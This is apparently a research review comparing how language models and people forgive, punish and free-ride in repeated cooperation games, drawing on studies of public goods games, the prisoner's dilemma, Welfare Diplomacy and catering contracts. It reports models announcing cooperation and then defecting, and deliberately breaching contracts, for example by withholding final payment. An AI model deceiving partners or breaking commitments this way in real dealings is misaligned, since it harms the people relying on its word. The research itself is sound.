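People usually contribute 40% to 60% of their tokens in the early rounds and less as the game goes on, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes an experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter in which fixed groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Contributions began near half and slowly declined, without reaching zero. Researchers link this pattern to conditional contribution, which means giving more when others do and less when they don't.

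Punishment can prevent the decline in contributions. In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions rose. In a 2006 study, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Many at first preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds about 93% chose the group with them.

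People are therefore not a lenient benchmark. To show that a model forgives free riders more than people do, an experiment would have to expose both to the same free riding and find that the model cuts its contributions less or spends less on punishment.

### Groups that could choose sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2006 experiment for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could keep or spend on one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away.

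The prompt gave the rules but no goal. Agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous records of everyone else. The program reshuffled the labels in these records every round, so an agent could punish someone for a low contribution in the current round but could not recognise a repeat offender.

The researchers compared four models without a long reasoning phase with five versions of OpenAI's reasoning models. "Free riding" in the table is the share of decisions in which a model contributed five tokens or fewer.

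| Player | Contributed | Chose sanctions | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 92% | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
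| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

The reasoning models contributed an average of 48% of their tokens, slightly more than the 40% sometimes quoted, and the other four models contributed an average of 77%. Only Llama contributed as much as people did.

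Over time, contributions rose or stayed high in the groups of models without a long reasoning phase, and fell to zero in the o1-mini groups. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort gave roughly fixed amounts, often ten tokens. Contributions fluctuated with o1-preview and with o3-mini at high effort, but the researchers ran each of these only once because of the cost, compared with five times for the other models.

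All the models spent more on rewards than on punishment, while people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models enforce cooperation in a fundamentally different way, and doubt that the models understand deterrence. The ratio of rewards to punishment does not show how much a model punished, so the last column estimates that from the average payoffs. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, which leaves the average unchanged, but each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, Llama's contributions would have given each agent about 51.2 tokens a round. The agents averaged 46.8, so they must have spent about 1.1 tokens each on punishment.

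By this estimate, Llama did spend tokens on punishment. Its ratio is low because it also spent about 17 tokens on rewards for every token it spent on punishment. o3-mini at high effort punished the most, and its agents earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The models that punished most included one with a long reasoning phase and one without, so punishment did not divide reasoning models from the others as contributions did.

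Llama's groups had no free riders, so none of this shows that Llama forgave them. The evidence for leniency is stronger for GPT-4o. Nearly half of its agents' contributions were between 6 and 14 tokens, and the agents almost never punished one another for them. Still, people typically give 10 of their 20 tokens at the start of such a game, and giving that much is hardly exploitation.

The agents' stated reasons also suggest that the high contributions had a cause other than forgiveness. Llama's stated reason for giving everything was that this would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. In a group of seven, a token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so contributing lowers an agent's own earnings unless other agents reward it. Llama's agents did reward one another heavily, which may have made contributing worthwhile. o1-mini's reasoning was instead that, without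 sanctions, it would earn most by contributing nothing, which is correct for a single round.

The difference between Llama and o1-mini persisted when the rules changed, although the researchers ran each variation only once. Llama contributed at least 86% of its tokens throughout. Surprisingly, o1-mini contributed least, 7%, when the multiplier was 2.5, which made contributions most productive. Presenting the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free riding from 69% to 46% of decisions. The broader claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative is less certain, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and the results for two-player games are mixed.

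### Contribution and punishment are separate

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the effect of reasoning on models from three companies, mostly in single-round games. In their public goods game, four players could contribute to a pool that doubled. Other games let the model pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate with it or with another player. Each model made 100 decisions per game.

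| Model | Contributed | Punished an offence against itself | Punished an offence against another player |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 74% | 81% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash always contributed and always punished. GPT-4o contributed almost as often but rarely punished players who had wronged it, though it nearly always punished on another player's behalf. A model can therefore contribute generously without being tolerant, and judging these two by contributions alone would make them seem almost equally forgiving.

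The reasoning versions of both models contributed and punished less. DeepSeek's models only partly fit this pattern. Contributions fell from 23% for V3 to zero for the reasoning model R1, but R1 punished more often than V3 when the victim was another player. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in up to 15 steps before answering, which lowered its contribution rate from 96% to 33%. This is stronger evidence that reasoning matters, because the underlying model stayed the same.

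Punishment in a one-round game can't change what the offender does next, so these results measure willingness to pay for punishment rather than its use to protect future cooperation. The study also had no human players. Its title refers to an earlier finding that people contributed more when they decided quickly, but other researchers dispute how to interpret it.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four to play ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them how long it would last. They ran 100 games for each mix. Groups with only GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate, while groups with only o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time.

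The mixed groups come closer to testing forgiveness, because GPT-4o faced players who often kept their tokens. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, and its contributions fell further when the group contained more o1 agents. The o1 agents began to contribute more. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started at a contribution rate of 95% and o1 at 20%, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%.

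Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, which Li and Shirado attribute to free riding. But any player who contributes less than the others earns more than they do, since everyone receives the same share of the pool, so the difference does not show that GPT-4o responded too weakly. Free riding also did not benefit o1 in the longer run, as groups with more o1 agents earned less.

### Repeated games with other models

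Another experiment produced a decline that looks more human. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three played ten rounds and were told the number of rounds in advance. Each round, a player either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, and the prompts were in English or Vietnamese.

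About 40% to 60% of players contributed at the start. Contributions fell to low levels by the end, and fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. Players contributed more when the multiplier was higher. With a multiplier of 2.9, a player gets back 0.97 tokens for each token contributed, and so loses only 0.03. With a multiplier of 1.1, the player gets back only 0.37 tokens, and even if everyone contributes fully, each player gains only one token.

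The resemblance to people may be partly due to the prompts. Huynh and colleagues told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and the selfish ones contributed at most about 2% of the time. The averages probably include both kinds of agent, in which case we would expect a starting rate near one half. We also can't tell from the decline whether agents were reacting to free riders or anticipating the known last round.

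In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in groups of five, with five tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. Before each decision, agents made a private plan and then told the group what they would do. After the round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted each player. They could therefore identify a free rider, but could respond only by withholding tokens.

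When all five players are copies of the same model, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. This makes it possible to calculate contributions from the published payoffs:

| Model | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 8% | 15% |

None of the three models was a generous contributor. Llama's contributions started at about the same level as people's but fell more steeply than people's usually do, and GPT-5.2 contributed almost nothing for most of the game. Claude's agents all announced contributions in the first round but kept their tokens. After that they mostly kept their word, and their contributions and trust in one another rose together.

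When two models were combined in one group, their payoffs differed little, by at most 0.45 tokens a round. Since everyone gets the same share of the pool, this gap equals the difference in contributions, which was therefore less than a tenth of the five tokens available. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Claude agents, each Claude agent gave a calculated average of 0.7 to 1.0 tokens, compared with 1.2 in all-Claude groups. Conditional contributors would be expected to show a small drop like this, though it may have other causes.

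Another game in the same study provides clearer evidence of continued cooperation with free riders. Five diners agree to split a bill, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone is better off if they all order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually announced a cheap dish at first and then ordered the expensive one.

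When one Llama agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it averaged 0.82 a round and they averaged 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62 each. These payoffs are consistent with the other four always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama would have earned 2 a round by always ordering the expensive dish.

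The gaps persisted for all ten rounds, so Llama kept cooperating quite often with players who had repeatedly exploited it. Its cooperation was not unconditional, since it ordered cheaply less often with these players than in groups of its own copies, where it did so almost every time. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments. If so, it kept cooperating more because it believed players who had already broken their promises than because it was generally willing to forgive.

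### One exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy

Older models were similarly credulous in a much more complex game. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) modifies the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Each year, a player earns points equal to the number of supply centres (key territories) it controls minus its number of military units. Players therefore do best if they all disarm, but a player who disarms becomes an easy target. Unlike players in a basic public goods game, they can retaliate against an individual aggressor by attacking its territory.

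The researchers proved for simplified maps that such retaliation can make early disarmament stable. They then tested whether agents built on language models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, could retaliate this way. Most agents disarmed over time when they played with copies of themselves, and GPT-4 achieved the highest collective welfare.

To test how well the agents resisted exploitation, the researchers built an opponent controlled at first by GPT-4. Once the other players had ten or fewer units in total, or three years had passed, it switched to a conquest program trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary Diplomacy. It switched back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points once it had captured more than ten centres or only two years were left.

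A single such exploiter could profit at the others' expense. Adding a second did not raise the measured gain, because the two shared the captured territory and only the less successful one's gain was counted. The other agents kept disarming next to aggressive neighbours and did not organise a joint defence. Mukobi and colleagues describe them as "extremely dovish and credulous", and found that they still attributed peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began.

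This is one of the clearest early examples of language models failing to punish a defector in a group, but forgiveness was only part of the problem. The agents also failed to defend against plausible attacks, which suggests that they played the game badly. The exploiter relied on a specialised conquest program, and prompting a language model to exploit the others worked much less well. The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, had no human players for comparison, and used models that are all now obsolete.

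### How directly the human comparison has been tested

Teo provides the closest comparison with people in a standard public goods game. Teo tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, under the rules of Herrmann and colleagues' experiment and compared the results with data from 96 of that experiment's participants. Human contributions declined over the ten rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Instruction-tuned versions also started with higher contributions than base versions.

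Teo interprets the flat contributions as a sign that the models choose a level of cooperation at the start and do not change it in response to what others do. The models also contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not cut back in the last round even though the prompt clearly identified it. This pattern supports Teo's view that they respond to the general type of game without working through its details.

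But Qwen's contributions may have stayed steady simply because its groups had no free riders. Each group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings, and if no copy gave much less than the others, a conditional contributor would have had no reason to cut back. People's contributions decline partly because their groups do contain free riders. The result therefore shows that Qwen's contributions held up better than people's, but not that Qwen was more forgiving toward players who gave nothing.

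In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), the model that best matched human play was usually less cooperative than people. The study used language models to repeat an earlier human experiment in which more than 600 players on networks each had several neighbours. Each player made one choice per round that applied to all neighbours, so defecting to punish one defector also hurt any neighbours who cooperated. The payoffs were 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator, and 0 for meeting a defector, whether the player cooperated or defected.

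The researchers tried nine open models and chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its overall cooperation was closest to people's. In the table, neighbours either stay the same or change every round.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, same neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Varying numbers of neighbours, same neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Regular grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% |
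| Varying numbers of neighbours, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% |

Llama 4 cooperated less than people in three of the four conditions. It also responded differently to how many neighbours had cooperated, even where the overall cooperation rates were similar. People ranged more widely than Llama 4 agents, from frequent defectors to frequent cooperators. The table does not describe language models in general, because other models behaved quite differently, and Qwen3 32B was the most cooperative of the nine.

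None of these group experiments gave models and people the same scripted free rider, so none directly tests whether models are more forgiving than humans in groups. The worked example at the start of this section could be used for such a test. One scripted player would keep all 20 tokens in every round, and researchers would compare how quickly people and models reduced their contributions. A second version would let players target the free rider for punishment, to test whether people and models were willing to pay the four tokens needed to cancel the free rider's gain.

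## Forgiveness rates across current models

Unlike the group experiments, several two-player studies from 2026 used scripted defectors, and most of the models they tested forgave very little. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April, reports the largest set of forgiveness rates. Each of its 25 models cooperated after at most a quarter of the other side's defections. But a low average rate doesn't show how a model treats a first lapse or an occasional defector, and two smaller studies found more mixed results.

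### Twenty-five models in ten games

Affonso's rates pool four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with six group games, such as public goods games. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds, usually ten, and the full history. Neutral letters stood for the two moves, and the program randomized the letters and their order so that a preference for a particular letter or for the first option could not be mistaken for cooperation.

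In the prisoner's dilemma, every model faced 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a constant defector and a random player. The 16 mostly cheaper models also played against one another, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The nine frontier models played only against the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

The table shows how often eight of the models cooperated after the other side cooperated and after it defected. The last two columns give a partner's average points per round, calculated with Axelrod's payoffs and assuming that the model always follows these two rates.

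| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Constant cooperator earns | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
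| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

All 25 forgiveness rates are below one third, the level above which an isolated defection increases the defector's score with these payoffs. But that threshold holds only for a player who always returns cooperation, and many of these models did not. Against Llama 3.3, a constant defector would earn 1.89 points a round and a constant cooperator only 0.43. Defecting is also the better choice against DeepSeek R1 and Ministral 14B.

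The defector's 1.89 points are still well below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so Llama 3.3 is not as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator. Its main fault is that it hardly ever rewards cooperation. GPT-5 Nano forgives almost nothing yet gives its partners the same incentive to defect, so a low forgiveness rate does not make a model a good reciprocator.

### What the pooled rates leave out

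In a ten-round game, a model can respond to nine of a constant defector's defections, and eight of those are repeats. A tit-for-two-tats player would forgive the first and punish the other eight, so its forgiveness rate would be only 11%, even though an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting could exploit it throughout the game.

The counts for the frontier models are also small. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% comes from 8 cooperative moves after 179 defections. If, for example, 25 of those defections were the first in their game and all 8 cooperative moves followed them, the rate after first defections would be 32%.

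The round-by-round results suggest that it was lower. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every game, but in only 70.8% of games in the second. Three of the 13 prisoner's dilemma scripts open with a defection and the random player does so half the time, so about 27% of opponents defect in round 1. The fall of 29 percentage points is roughly what we would expect if Claude punished nearly every opening defection at once. This is only an inference, because the other cooperation games had different opponents. A model might also treat a lapse after several rounds of mutual cooperation more gently than a defection in round 1.

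Affonso classifies the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" and describes their play as consistent with grim trigger. To qualify, a model must cooperate after more than 60% of cooperative moves and after less than 3% of defections. Perfect tit-for-tat meets both criteria, with rates of 100% and 0%, so a model can meet them without holding a grudge. Small differences in forgiveness can also separate the types. Gemini 3 Pro forgave 5 of 181 defections, three fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which is classified as a "strict reciprocator".

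The known last round complicates the comparison further. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round 9 and in none in round 10. One in nine of a model's replies comes in the last round, so always defecting there lowers its rate of cooperation after cooperation by roughly ten percentage points, even if the model isn't punishing earlier defections. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of games in round 10, whereas people usually do so in 10% to 20% of such games, according to the human research that Affonso cites. But Claude was mostly cooperating with partners who had cooperated, so most of this cooperation was not forgiveness.

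### Changes between model generations

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, and Google's became more cooperative. Forgiveness fell in both families between the first and last generation tested.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
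| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about seven times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash but forgave far less. Overall cooperation is therefore a poor predictor of forgiveness, and a developer who wants a more cooperative model may not have to accept a more exploitable one.

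The trends do not hold consistently in larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in only 35.7%, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The published rates imply that defection would less than double, from about 50% of rounds to 94%, if a company moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

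Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its cheaper Haiku models, but part of this gap comes from the opponents. Opponents defected in half of the rounds that Claude Haiku 4.5 could respond to, and in 28% of those that Claude Opus 4.6 could. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents' moves and kept its own response rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%, which closes nearly half the gap. This may overstate the opponents' effect, because Haiku's own defections probably provoked some of theirs. Forgiveness rates were almost the same, at 5.1% for Haiku and 4.5% for Opus.

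The conditional rates also help show whether a reasoning phase makes the same model stricter with defectors, which overall cooperation could not settle. With reasoning turned on, Claude Haiku 4.5's forgiveness fell from 5.1% to 3.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Both models also cooperated slightly less after cooperation. Reasoning therefore made them a little stricter, though they were already strict without it. A reasoning model is not always less forgiving than its counterpart, however, since DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a forgiveness rate of 22.8%, compared with 8.8% for V3.

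### Five strategies measured directly

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed opponents by asking models for single moves in set situations. The prompt described a repeated game with Axelrod's payoffs and told the model what both players had done in the previous round. They asked each model 50 times about the first round and 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. The answers give a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round, which we can use to calculate results against any opponent.

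All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 82% of the time. They differed mainly after a defection. The last two columns below, again calculated, give a partner's average points in a very long game.

| Model | After the partner exploited it | After it exploited the partner | After mutual defection | Constant defector earns | Alternator earns |
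|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 2.72 | 2.87 |

A constant defector would do as well as a cooperator against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, even though both models look completely unforgiving in the first column. After being exploited, both models defect for one round, which ends in mutual defection, then cooperate and are exploited again. The defector alternates between 5 points and 1 point, an average of 3. The models' forgiveness rate g against this partner is one half, the threshold at which constant defection earns as much as cooperation.

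The defector collects the 5 points first, so any chance that the game will end breaks the tie in favor of defecting. Pal and colleagues found that with a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, neither model's strategy was still an equilibrium, meaning that some other strategy could earn more against it than it earns against itself. GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remained equilibria.

Claude's strategy, which game theorists call Forgiver, nevertheless won 12 of the 15 tournaments that the researchers calculated from the five models' answers. Each tournament was based on a different version of the experiment. The other four strategies nearly always returned cooperation, so Forgiver lost little by resuming cooperation quickly. It would have lost much more against a constant defector, but none took part.

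### Two rounds of history

The researchers then repeated the questions with the previous two rounds in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 became stricter. If the partner returned to cooperation in the round after exploiting it, Claude cooperated in the next round. If the partner kept defecting, Claude cooperated again only after two rounds of mutual defection, so a constant defector would face cooperation in one round out of three and average 2.33 points per round. GPT-5's answers would give a constant defector almost the same average. Both averages are below the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation, which suggests that some of the forgiveness in the first experiment occurred because the models couldn't see the partner's record.

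Llama 3.3 changed in the opposite direction. It cooperated in 38 of 50 trials after a single defection that followed mutual cooperation, in none after the partner had exploited it twice in a row, and in all after mutual defection. A constant defector would therefore face a repeating cycle of two cooperative moves and one defection, and would average 3.67 points. A partner that alternated between cooperation and defection would average about 3.71. By this measure, Llama forgave enough that both patterns would score higher than cooperation.

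Llama was probably also more lenient than people. People forgave 13% to 42% of first defections in the error-free games that Fudenberg and colleagues discuss, whereas Llama forgave 76%. Those games had different payoffs and continuation probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Llama's leniency, however, varied with the prompt even when the payoffs were the same. It forgave 26% of exploitations when the prompt showed one earlier round without specifying which one, 6% when the exploitation had happened in the first round, and none when the prompt included a probability that the game would end. A single forgiveness rate for Llama would therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

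The labels may also have contributed. Pal and colleagues always used the letter L for cooperation and listed it first. In a one-round game, Llama chose L in all 50 trials, Gemini in eight, and three other models in none. In another version, a player who cooperated lost 10 points and the partner gained 10, so the pair gained nothing overall. Llama still chose L in 47 of 50 trials after the partner had exploited it. In Affonso's games, where labels and order varied, the same model cooperated after only 14.3% of cooperative moves, while in Pal and colleagues' games it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Some of Llama's apparent forgiveness may have been a preference for the letter or for the first option. This is conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama switched to R when the researchers instructed it to exploit its partner.

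### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

The safe level of forgiveness is lower in shorter games, so a sensible player should forgive less as the chance of the game ending rises. Pal and colleagues told the models that each round had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of being the last.

- Claude Sonnet 4 kept exactly the same strategy at all four levels. At 50%, constant defection would earn an expected 7.33 points against it, compared with 6 for cooperation.
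- GPT-5 adjusted in the right direction. Its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 100% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest, and its cooperation after exploiting the partner fell from 86% to 18%.
- Llama played grim trigger almost perfectly at every level, so it reacted to the mention of a stopping probability but not to its size.

Changing the payoffs had a similar effect. In these versions, a player who cooperated gave up x points and the partner gained 10, and the researchers raised x from 0 to 9 one point at a time. Claude used the same strategy at every value of x. A constant defector would average x + 5 points against it and a cooperator 10, so defecting earns more when x is above 5. GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 100% at x = 0 to 48% at x = 9. This change was in the right direction but too small, since a constant defector would still average about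 12.2 points at x = 9. Gemini and GPT-4o almost never cooperated after any defection once x reached 5, and were much harder to exploit.

Llama's forgiveness followed no clear pattern. It forgave 10% of exploitations at a cost of 5 and 44% at a cost of 8, although the safe limit for a player who otherwise returns cooperation drops from 50% to 20% between those costs.

The models also played complete ten-round games against one another, one for each pair. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of its games and the others never defected. These games show that the models cooperate readily with one another, but they don't measure forgiveness, because no defection occurred early enough for the other player to respond.

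### Broken contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., August 2026) tested newer models on a more realistic kind of defection. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out catering contracts over 11 weeks. Weeks in which the customer paid alternated with weeks in which the supplier bought ingredients and delivered meals. Each model played both roles under 180 prewritten contracts and was told to maximise its own return.

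One scripted partner broke the contract from the start by never paying or never delivering. The first results column below gives the share of relevant games in which a model breached the contract at least once in response. The second gives the share of turns in which the model still kept to the contract after the partner had broken it.

| Role and model | Answered the breach | Still complied afterwards |
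|---|---|---|
| Customer: Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 22.2% |
| Customer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Customer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Supplier: Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 9.9% |
| Supplier: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 5.8% |
| Supplier: GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |

The second column is closer to the forgiveness rate g, because a single retaliation, even after weeks of tolerance, can put a model in the first. By the second measure, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped complying immediately and Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to stop. As a supplier, Claude lost an average of 19.6 units of profit to customers who never paid, and Gemini lost 11.4. For comparison, a scripted supplier that complied until the customer broke the contract earned 49.0 units with a customer that followed the same rule.

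Some patience may be reasonable for a customer. Ingredients could spoil or go missing in some of the simulated environments, and the customer could not see the supplier's stock, so a first missed delivery might have been bad luck. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation when a supplier never delivers anything. A supplier that receives no payment has no reason to suspect bad luck, so Claude's losses in that role are harder to justify.

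Forgiveness was still a smaller problem in these contracts than the models' own breaches. When the scripted partner complied for as long as the model did, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. Sajja and colleagues found that breaches remained common when the contracts were easy to fulfil. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, they classed 93.6% of breaches by models playing the customer as deliberate.

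## GPT-4 and GPT-5.2: models that punish longer than people

GPT-4 was strict toward defectors well before the models of 2026. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that the OpenAI model never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once. This was a year before Fontana and colleagues reported on the more forgiving Llama 2. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and no people faced the same scripted partner for comparison. The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos is more informative because people and GPT-5.2 played the same game. GPT-5.2 punished for longer than the people did, but it is less clear that it was harsher than people would have been in its place.

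### GPT-4 and a partner who defects once

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games with T, R, P and S set at 10, 8, 5 and 0. The prompt gave the number of rounds, the payoffs and the earlier moves, and labelled the two options F and J. GPT-4 answered with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing. The temperature was zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so each result effectively comes from a single game.

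One scripted partner defected in round 1 and then cooperated for the other nine rounds, to test whether a model would trust it again. The table compares results for this partner and two with simpler scripts, as published by Akata and colleagues in 2025.

| Partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 9 | 90 | 10 |
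| Always defects | 9 | 45 | 55 |

GPT-4 played exactly as grim trigger would in all three games. It could have earned 100 points by defecting against the constant cooperator, but it cooperated throughout and earned 80. When an opponent defected only in the first round, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game.

GPT-4 also scored higher by refusing to forgive. It earned 90 points. By calculation, tit-for-tat would have punished in round 2 and cooperated from round 3, and both players would have finished with 74. GPT-4 did better because its scripted partner kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, which a person probably would not have done. The partner earned only 10 points, so the two players together earned 100 instead of 148.

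To check whether GPT-4 had failed to realise that the partner would keep cooperating, the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. It evidently understood the information but used it to exploit the partner. Its earlier refusal to cooperate is therefore harder to interpret, since some of that may have been exploitation too. But its restraint toward a partner that always cooperated suggests that punishment was at least part of the explanation.

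The result did not depend much on wording. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options and expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. In all but two of these versions, GPT-4 and the one-time defector cooperated with each other in at most 10% of rounds, whereas tit-for-tat would have done so in 80%. Both exceptions used coins. Adding a cover story, an explicit goal or more rounds made no difference. The checks that changed the relative size of the payoffs used a coordination game, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would respond to a different prisoner's dilemma.

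Two other models in the same study, Llama 2 and OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, did the opposite and cooperated in every round with the constant defector, which scored 100 points to their zero. Both also cooperated in every round with every other partner, so they may simply have preferred one of the two options rather than forgiven the defector. The researchers had already excluded several smaller open models for choosing whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

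GPT-4 was probably stricter than people, though the evidence is indirect. In the error-free games studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, people who had just punished a defection returned to cooperation 19% of the time. GPT-4 had eight chances to return after its first punishment and never did. A person with an independent 19% chance of returning each time would return at least once in about 81% of such games. The true figure might be higher, because GPT-4's partner had visibly gone back to cooperating.

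### Fallible partners and predicted moves

Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. They took the idea from Fudenberg and colleagues, whose participants forgave more when a computer sometimes flipped their moves. GPT-4 now began cooperating again in round 3, after seeing the partner cooperate once. Tit-for-tat would have resumed cooperating in the same round.

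In the terms used for people, the sentence made GPT-4 more forgiving after it had punished. If GPT-4 still punished in round 2, as the timing suggests, the sentence did not make it lenient toward the first defection. In people, by contrast, most of the change was in how they treated a first defection. GPT-4 was also only told that mistakes were possible and never faced any.

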